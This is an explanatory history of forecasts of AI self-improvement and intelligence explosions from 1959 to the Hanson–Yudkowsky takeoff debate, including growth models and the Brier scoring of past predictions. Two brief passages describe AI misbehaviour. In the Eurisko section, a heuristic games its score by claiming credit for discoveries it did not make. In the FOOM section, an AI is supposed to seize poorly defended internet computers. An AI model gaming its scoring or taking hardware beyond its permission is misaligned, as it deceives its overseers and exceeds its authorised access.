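# How Forecasts of AI Self-Improvement Have Fared

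## What these forecasts claim and how they are scored

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better or faster. People have been forecasting it since 1959. Some named the year it would begin, and others estimated how quickly AI would advance after that. The most recent claims concern laboratories where part of the process is already running. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at leading AI companies now hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some hand over all of their coding.

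An intelligence explosion is the narrower case in which this loop makes each round of improvement come faster than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The term "recursive self-improvement" is newer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tentatively trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in 2001 and find that people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technology in history. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Under either definition, the loop can run without causing an intelligence explosion.

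### How the loop works

If a laboratory trains a model that can write experiment code, run the experiments and interpret the results, it can run many copies at once, so its effective research workforce grows as soon as the model is ready. That workforce finds better training methods, which make the next model more capable or cheaper to run, and the workforce grows again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this software feedback loop because a laboratory can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They point out that engineers have long used tools powered by better chips to design new chips, so the new element would be how much of the work the technology itself does.

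Economists model the loop with an equation that they borrow from the study of innovation. Write A for the quality of AI software. Assume that AI has taken over all of the research, so that the effective workforce grows in proportion to A, and ignore any shortage of computing power or data. Then, with c a constant:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ = 1, doubling the workforce doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, because people (or AI systems) working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, as economists do. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces. Each doubling of A therefore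 multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the first ten, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take about forty months in total.

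If ideas are harder to find, with β = 2 and λ still at 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The first takes one year, the second two and the third four, so ten doublings take 1,023 years. AI does all of the research in both cases, and in the slow one it still improves itself by the same amount every year. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an explosion need not follow if returns diminish fast enough, contrary to Good, who thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. When λ and β are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. Many authors ask whether the ratio λ/β, which they write as r, exceeds 1, which is the same as asking whether λ exceeds β.

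The equation is a simplification, as most of its users admit. In the fast case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. He also points out that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, A can still grow faster than any exponential but cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. In much of this work, A measures efficiency, meaning how many AI workers a given stock of chips can run, rather than how clever each worker is.

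The equation also leaves out most of what might slow the loop. Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues list limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. There is mixed evidence on whether limits on computing power would stop an explosion, only indirect evidence on whether hard-to-automate tasks would, and no evidence on the slow processes.

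### Arrival, takeoff speed and present effect

Forecasters in this area make three kinds of claim, and the same person can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

A claim about arrival gives a date by which AI will be able to do all or a stated part of AI research. One example is OpenAI's aim of building an AI researcher model by March 2028, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, although a company's target is a statement of intent as well as a prediction. Such claims are easy to check if someone defined the event beforehand, but often nobody did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters, but that a lot remains even when forecasters share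 both definitions and data.

A claim about takeoff speed concerns how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The best-known scheme, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, divides takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if returns to research effort stay at the levels that the historical data suggest and no other bottleneck emerges. Nobody can show such a claim to be wrong until full automation arrives. Scoring also depends on how a forecast defines an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues define it as years of advances compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. If five years of progress took five months and then levelled off, the event would count only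 under the first definition.

The remaining kind of claim is about how much AI speeds up AI research now. Anyone with the data could in principle settle it, but only a few companies have the data. People who quote a multiple also often don't make clear what it is a multiple of.

### Why a faster researcher is not a faster laboratory

Personal speed-up is how much faster one worker completes tasks with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how much faster a laboratory's models improve than they did in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause.

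Suppose coding takes five days of a ten-day research project, and thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues take the other five. Doubling coding speed cuts the project to seven and a half days, and making coding ten times faster cuts it to five and a half. Even infinitely fast coding would leave the other five days, so output can at most double. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/(1−f), where f is the share of time the accelerated stage originally took. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes a fifth of the time. Making that stage twenty times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and the ceiling is 1.25.

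This deliberately strict arithmetic assumes that tasks follow one another in a fixed order and that extra code cannot substitute for other work. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested these assumptions against Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). If the non-coding half of research were a hard bottleneck and no faster than before, code output could at most have doubled. So either researchers must be getting some use out of the extra code, or lines of code are a poor measure.

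Kwa estimated that an eightfold rise in code corresponded to a rise of about 2.8 times in each researcher's output, assuming researchers can partly substitute code for other work. Research also needs computing power, which coding tools do not supply, and accounting for this lowered the estimated speed-up of the whole research effort to about 1.8 times. The 2.8 figure could be too high if AI writes wordier code or if people now write code that was never worth writing. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

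The step from researchers' productivity to the laboratory's progress is the least certain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) gives a best guess that a fourfold labour speed-up would make AI progress 1.75 times faster. Under the rule Kwa used, the same speed-up would make progress about 2.1 times faster, and neither figure comes from an experiment.

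Self-reports are a further problem. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in the value of the work, because people with AI take on tasks that it does quickly and that they would otherwise have skipped. In a separate review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

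In METR's investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, while the models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. These figures are compatible because they measure different quantities. The second does not isolate the effect of AI, since better ideas or more chips can also speed up a laboratory's progress.

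### Two ways of measuring progress

To say that progress has sped up, somebody has to measure progress. Two measures recur in the forecasts of the 2020s.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person five hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate, so a forecast that omits the rate is incomplete. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's result for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a difference of about a factor of ten.

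A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. An index lets analysts compare models across years, even though individual benchmarks became too easy to tell them apart. Its weakness is that the measured rate of progress depends on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same improvement is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, progress that is "twice as fast" on a capabilities index could be a different multiple on another, equally defensible scale.

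Both measures also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise AI systems, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. A forecast of faster "AI progress" might therefore come true in AI laboratories but not outside them.

### Scoring a forecast

One way to judge a new forecast is to check how similar ones turned out. The reference class is the set of past forecasts that the judge treats as comparable, and the base rate is the share of them that came true. People mostly disagree about which reference class to use. A 2026 claim that AI will automate all AI research within two years could be compared with dated predictions of human-level machines, with product deadlines that technology companies set themselves, or with extrapolations of a measured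 trend. There is no reason to expect these classes to have the same base rate.

An open forecast is one whose time window has not yet closed. Counting it as a hit or a miss would be premature, so it has to stay out of the tally, but excluding it distorts the success rate. By November 2026 no AI system had taken over the whole of AI research, so every forecast that this would happen by an earlier date has failed, and every forecast with a later date is still open. The success rate among closed forecasts of this event is therefore necessarily zero, and it would still be zero on the day before the event. Forecasts of intermediate steps, or of the speed of a measurable trend, avoid this problem and test forecasting skill more fairly.

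A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. One resolved forecast is not enough to judge calibration, and a dozen is barely enough. Sarma and colleagues call the shortage of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the usual measure for single forecasts that state a probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who said 90% scores 0.81, one who said 50% scores 0.25, and one who said 20% scores 0.04. If it does happen, the same three score 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Squaring the difference penalizes a confident mistake far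 more than a hesitant one.

The rule also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the real chance of an event is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% can expect an average score of 0.16. Saying 50% to be safe gives 0.25, and rounding down to 0% gives 0.20. Most early forecasters stated no probability, which makes their predictions hard to score. If "machines will do this within twenty years" is read as 100%, a failed prediction scores 1, the worst possible, even though the forecaster may not have meant to sound so sure.

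### Forecasters who limit their own claims

Many forecasters deliberately limit their claims by giving a range, setting a condition, or declining to predict beyond a certain point. METR estimated that Anthropic's current pace was about twice the earlier one but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two, in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Sarma and colleagues decline to endorse any specific forecast or scenario.

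Such limits are defensible because they are often true. Somebody who does not know whether β is 0.5 or 2 does not know whether a thousandfold improvement would take forty months or a thousand years, and a single date would hide that uncertainty. Brier scoring also favours cautious forecasters whenever their caution is warranted.

Limiting a claim can protect it from being proved wrong without improving it. A range from 1.3 to 3 covers both a modest gain and a tripling, so few plausible outcomes would fall outside it. Nobody scores a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, and a forecaster who declines to give a forecast cannot be wrong.

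Scoring can separate warranted from unwarranted caution in some of these cases. Needless timidity worsens a forecaster's score, as the 0.64 for the 20% forecaster shows, and a judge can check how often outcomes fall inside a forecaster's ranges and how wide those ranges had to be. Conditions and refusals mostly can't be scored this way. Readers have to check instead whether the forecaster said in advance what would count as a miss, and whether other people kept the stated limits when they repeated the headline number. Whether forecasters who hedged in these ways came closer to what happened, or just left less to check, is an open question for the historical record.

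## 1959–2005: forecasts that gave a date

The earliest forecast in the record is from I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that somebody built one within the next hundred years. He considered that "odds on", or more likely than not.

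### Good's useful brain and his ultraintelligent machine

Good's estimate of 20 years, divided or multiplied by 1½, gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. Nobody built a useful artificial brain in those years, at least not in his sense of a machine close to being able to design a better one.

Because of the condition, Good's forecast can no longer come true, but it could still turn out to be void. The range was wrong if somebody builds such a brain by about 2059, and otherwise it never applied. If the language models of the 2020s qualify, the job took more than sixty years, which is over three times Good's central guess. He had allowed for a factor of one and a half.

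Good didn't say how often he expected a range like this to hold. If he meant about two times in three, and "odds on" meant 60%, his overall probability for 1972–1989 was about 40%, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. Dropping the condition and treating the range as certain would give a score of 1.

Good's reasons were mostly about components. He took the human cortex to have about five billion neurons, and he expected electronic parts to be small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also thought that designers could search intelligently where evolution had been "wasteful and blind", and that people could study conscious thought by introspection. Some of this held up well, but none of it shows how much work the design would take, so the 20 years is a guess, as he called it.

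Good was much less guarded about what would follow. Once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. He expected the transition from a useful machine to an explosion to be very short, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size. His claim about usefulness looks wrong, since banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, when no machine was close to human ability across the board. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, reads the report as apparently predicting an intelligence explosion within a few decades. Good gave a date only for the useful brain, but the reading is fair because he expected the explosion to follow very soon after.

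Good returned to the subject in 1965 with a stricter definition: an ultraintelligent machine was one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. In the same sentence he claimed it would be the last invention people needed to make, though elsewhere he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. No such machine had been built by the end of 2000. Read as 51%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

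Good was arguing against people who saw no point in the project. He cites B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless when people could make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this showed that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the intelligence explosion. A machine of ordinary intelligence might be uneconomical, but its value would lie in what it designed next. This is a decent argument about mechanism, but it doesn't help predict the date, and Good's dates moved later. In 1959 his central guess was about 20 years away. By 1970 he had a timeline that pointed to 1993 or 1994, still more than 20 years away.

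### A quotation that Minsky disputed

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that a machine with ordinary human intelligence was three to eight years away. The machine would then teach itself at great speed, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. This implied that the machine would arrive between 1973 and 1978 and that its takeoff would last less than two years, but neither happened.

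Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both discuss the dispute in their histories of AI. The quotation is among the most famous failed predictions in the field, and people who repeat it often leave out Minsky's denial.

Part of *Life*'s account matches what Minsky published under his own name. In 1966 he wrote that programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement" would set off "a rapid evolutionary process", but he gave no date. It seems fair to credit Minsky with the mechanism and to treat the timeline as *Life*'s version of what he said. A tally of failed forecasts can include this one, but it is weak evidence of how confident Minsky was.

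### Eurisko, a program that changed its own rules

Later in the 1970s, Douglas Lenat at Stanford began building Eurisko, a program of roughly the kind that Good and Minsky had described. Its predecessor, AM, looked for interesting mathematical concepts by making small changes to the definitions of known ones. AM chose which changes to try using heuristics, or rules of thumb, all of which Lenat had written by hand. It did well in elementary mathematics and then slowed down. Lenat believed this was because it had reached new concepts but was still using rules that suited the old ones, so he made the rules in Eurisko open to change as well.

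Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record with entries for the conditions in which it applied, the actions it called for, and a number for its worth. A heuristic could operate on the records of other heuristics or on its own record. A heuristic that fired too often might get a narrower condition, and one that worked in several similar cases might get a more general condition. The program then tested the new version and adjusted its worth according to the results. It gave more computing time to heuristics of higher worth.

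The best-known success of Lenat's program Eurisko came in 1981, in a national tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller*, where players designed fleets of warships under a fixed budget. Eurisko ran simulated battles overnight, and each morning Lenat reviewed the results and threw out the bad ideas. The resulting fleet won, and Eurisko won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%.

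Letting the heuristics change also caused a failure that Lenat described in a 1983 paper. One new heuristic's worth rose almost to the maximum, though it had discovered nothing. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could alter the program's code, they could have altered any ordinary safeguard too, so Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code that no heuristic could change.

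*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, explains much of why the improvement did not compound. AM had benefited from Lisp, the language in which Lenat wrote it. Basic mathematical concepts are short programs in Lisp, and changing one piece often produces another meaningful concept. Heuristics are longer, and changing one piece usually produces nonsense. Lenat himself made the deepest improvement to Eurisko when he redesigned how it represented heuristics, so that small changes made sense more often. He also had to supply the starting concepts in each new subject, and the discoveries thinned out once the program had worked through them. He concluded that Eurisko lacked general knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand.

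Most of what is known about Eurisko comes from Lenat's own accounts, so the division of credit between him and the program is hard to check. Fifteen years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) still considered it the best existing example of a "seed AI", his term for a program that starts out less capable than a person and redesigns itself to become more capable. He also regretted that its source code wasn't available. If Eurisko was still the best example, the technique had hardly advanced in the meantime.

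### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI got its name, published what may be the first explicit mathematical model of the self-improvement loop. His 1985 paper, *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, models how much computing a dollar buys and the size of the research community, counting both people and machines that can do equivalent work. He assumed that a larger community improves computers proportionally faster, and that society spends a fixed sum on research machines each year. As computers improve, that sum adds more machine researchers, which speeds up further improvement. In this model, computing per dollar becomes infinite after a finite time, which Solomonoff called the infinity point.

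Suppose the human community alone would double computing per dollar every four years. If the budget initially adds machines equal to a tenth of that community each year, the model reaches infinity after about 11 years. If it adds only a hundredth, the model takes about 21 years. Cutting the starting budget tenfold less than doubles the wait because the feedback drives the model's growth.

Solomonoff expected his equations to break down before the infinity point. More seriously, he did not account for improvements becoming harder to find. His curve also starts only when machines can do research, so it does not by itself give a calendar date, and by November 2026 there was still no complete sequence of events to compare it with.

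### Vinge's two deadlines

In the late 1980s and 1990s, forecasters began basing their predictions on computer hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to reproduce the retina, whose computations researchers understood fairly well. He then scaled that figure up to the whole brain and got about 10 trillion operations per second. He projected that a supercomputer would reach that level by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

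Because computing power grows exponentially, dates of this kind change little when the estimate of the computing power needed is wrong. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years. This robustness probably made the method more convincing than it should have been, since it applies only to when the hardware arrives and not to how long the software takes to write.

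The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge based his forecast on the same trend. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

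Vinge's first statement missed, because no superhuman intelligence existed by March 2023, thirty years after he made it. Elsewhere in the essay he says that the creation itself would happen within thirty years, so the forecast missed even if people already had the "means" by 2023. The second statement was right that superhuman intelligence wouldn't arrive before 2005, and it stays open until the end of 2030. The second is the better one to judge his forecast by, because he offered it as the precise version.

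His own evidence supported a later limit than 2030. He reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. He also thought that the software would take many false starts, so machine minds would arrive only after hardware had gone well past the brain. A minority at the workshop thought that computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If computing power doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 66 years, until about 2058.

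Vinge expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s if his forecast was wrong, either because single neurons were far more capable than most people believed or because machine minds were impossible. Performance would level off because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but total computing power kept growing as manufacturers put more processors side by side. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) pointed to machines performing a thousand trillion operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain. He kept his 2005–2030 range and now described the Singularity as the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome.

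Vinge's forecast is looser about what counts as success than its dates suggest. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. He expected the human–computer route to be much easier than pure AI, and thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Someone who interpreted that route generously could have declared the forecast fulfilled years ago, but a strict reading requires an entity that is clearly beyond human intelligence and speeds up progress.

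Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought it was a point "where our models must be discarded". He said it would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise the researchers who caused it. But he had "only analogies", chiefly the rise of humans among the animals, for what the world would be like a month or two later. In 2010 he was asked whether people knew any more about that world, and he said no, because the most capable minds in it would be beyond human understanding.

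This limit concerns what can be forecast, whereas Good's factor of 1½ concerned timing. It is reasonable, since a forecaster can't work out the plans of something much cleverer. But it applies only after the dated event, so it excused almost none of the claims that anyone could score. Vinge didn't entirely keep to it. He went on to discuss human extinction as one possibility and suggested that the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about minds unlike sped-up human ones.

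### Yudkowsky's four years

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he joined the argument on the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for technological optimists. He claimed that smarter beings would invent still smarter ones and that this was why "everything goes to infinity". Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology and later an economics professor, objected that improvements might get harder so quickly that even smarter beings would take longer to make each one. Yudkowsky (1996) replied on 16 November, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, by putting his argument as arithmetic.

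Computing power doubles every two years. Suppose that computers themselves now do the research, and that each doubling still needs two years of work as the researchers experience them. After the first doubling the researchers run twice as fast, so they get through their next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

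The sum is correct and gives infinite computing power four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. This result depends on the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of research as the one before. In the equation economists now use, this means that β is zero and ideas never get harder to find.

Suppose instead that each doubling needs q times as much research as the last. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes q/2 times as long as the last, and the total is 2/(1 − q/2) years. That is Yudkowsky's four years if q = 1, eight years if q = 1.5, and forty if q = 1.9. At q = 2 every doubling takes two years, as it did before the computers took over, and above 2 each doubling takes longer than the last, so in both cases the total is infinite. The forecast therefore depends on q, and Yudkowsky had offered no evidence for its value.

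Yudkowsky thought he had answered Hanson by arguing that infinitely fast machines could complete any task, however hard it became. But designing the next chip is also a task, and whether the machines become infinitely fast depends on how hard it is. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computing power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still needed an argument for the claim that computing power doubles every two subjective years. That claim is even harder to defend because faster researchers can't make chip factories any quicker to build.

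Within two days Yudkowsky had published the argument in an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He said in announcing it that the essay explained the "futility" of discussing life after the event, so his forecast stopped at about the same point as Vinge's. A later version of the essay gave a date. In that version, as quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), current computing speeds and an estimate of the brain's processing power "match" in 2021, and adding the four years puts the infinity in 2025. The 2021 date was too early for machines equal to human researchers. The four-year interval hasn't been tested, because it begins only when machines reach that level.

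In *The Plan to Singularity* he also set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI, and preferred 2005. This was a project deadline, and it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction. He said it was "not the most likely date" and chose it because he feared that nanotechnology could destroy humanity first.

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes a 2001 forecast in which Yudkowsky estimated that his own small team's AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He called this only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding. No such system had appeared by the end of 2020. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outwards until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely. The wider range did express doubt, but his real guess was so far off that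 adding five years at the late end didn't make the forecast correct.

Yudkowsky has since put a notice on his website telling readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he doesn't share. In a later dialogue about AI timelines, he credited his teenage self with having been plainly wrong in a way he could notice, which he thought better than hiding the same bad reasoning behind a wide, respectable-looking probability distribution.

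Garfinkel objected that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mostly concerned his slowness to see the danger of AI and hardly touched on why the forecasts had failed. Garfinkel also acknowledged that he had picked unflattering examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had been about twenty and had labelled his dates as guesses. His youth is a reason to give the forecasts less weight as evidence about him today, but it doesn't change how accurate they were.

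Yudkowsky's change of view is clearer on the arithmetic itself. He later wrote that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the trend behind the 1996 calculation. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as a set of open questions. That was Hanson's original point, although Yudkowsky still argued for a sudden takeoff on other grounds.

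### The dates still ahead

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose later dates than most, and those dates have not yet arrived. Moravec's *Robot* (1999) describes four generations of robots at ten-year intervals, with minds roughly comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and, by about 2040, a human. His 1988 forecast of supercomputer speed came true, if one accepts his estimate of the brain's computing power, but the faster machines did not have human-level minds.

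Kurzweil also extrapolated computing power, and argued that the exponential trend was older than the microchip and would outlast it. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which it must convince judges in conversation that it is human, by 2029. He expected the Singularity around 2045, according to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machine intelligence in that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. There is no agreed way to measure this, so it may still be unclear after 2045 whether he was right.

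Later systematic counts of old AI predictions covered many more forecasters. The table lists only the forecasts above, with their status as of November 2026.

| Forecast | Window | Limits the forecaster set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | About 1972–1989 | Only if built within 100 years, which was "odds on" | Missed, or void if nobody builds one by about 2059 |
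| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | "More probable than not" | Missed |
| Minsky in *Life*, 1970: ordinary human intelligence, then genius within months | 1973–1978 | None in print; Minsky disputed the quotation | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985: computing per dollar heads for infinity | A finite time after machines join the research | Fixed spending; equations fail near the infinity | No calendar date to score |
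| Moravec, 1988: a supercomputer matches the brain's processing power | By about 2010 | Hardware only | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1988: a thousand-dollar computer does the same | By about 2030 | Hardware only | Open |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" | By March 2023 | None | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: surprise if outside the stated years | 2005–2030 | No stated probability; no models of what follows | Open |
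| Yudkowsky, 1996: infinite computing power | Four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence | None on the arithmetic | Condition not met |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: his team's AI passes human level | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | "Only a guess"; depended on funding | Missed; he later disowned his early writings |
| Moravec, 1999: robots with human-level minds | By about 2040 | Earlier generations as milestones | Open |
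| Kurzweil, 1999: a machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Depends on the rules of the test | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity | About 2045 | None on the date | Open |

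## 2008–2014: the debate over a sudden or gradual takeoff

By 2008 Yudkowsky had given up the kind of hardware arithmetic behind his 1996 date and was instead forecasting how progress would unfold. He argued that at some point one AI project would improve itself in a short burst and end up far ahead of everyone else. He called this "FOOM". Robin Hanson, who had objected to the 1996 arithmetic, thought this scenario very unlikely. They debated it on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared, mostly in November and December 2008, and again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

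Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, but would not say in which decade. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI, written by programmers, would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Yudkowsky's case for one runaway project

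Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over the world. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became unusually productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

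Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains. Natural selection had improved brains without changing much itself, and brains had then built up science without being redesigned. An AI that found a better way to store memories could use it to improve itself, and the improved AI would then look for the next improvement.

His next premise was that intelligence doesn't get much harder to improve as it approaches human level. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate our size. He also thought human reasoning had so many visible flaws that an AI could get well past it just by correcting them. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anybody how to build a car. The evolutionary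 record is also weak evidence about deliberate design above human level, because it comes from a blind search below that level.

Yudkowsky concluded from these premises that a self-improving AI would either fizzle out, as Eurisko had, or explode. Steady growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely. In the equation that economists now use, exactly steady growth does require λ and β to be equal, but growth stays nearly steady for a long time if they are close. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 8.6 years when λ exceeds β by 0.05, and 11.7 years when it falls short by 0.05. AI could therefore become a thousand times better at a fairly even pace without λ and β being exactly equal.

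Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. An AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and get thousands of times more hardware within minutes, whereas human ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. He also suspected a good enough design could match a human mind on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. In 2011 he guessed researchers still needed about ten insights as big as the best they already had.

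Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for why a single project would keep the gains. He pointed out that the AI programs of 2008 had very little in common. Even two AIs running the same code would form their own concepts after seeing the same apple, and would need a special language to exchange them. A project could apply an improvement to its own AI at once, but would struggle to sell it to a rival whose AI worked differently.

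### Hanson's case from economic history

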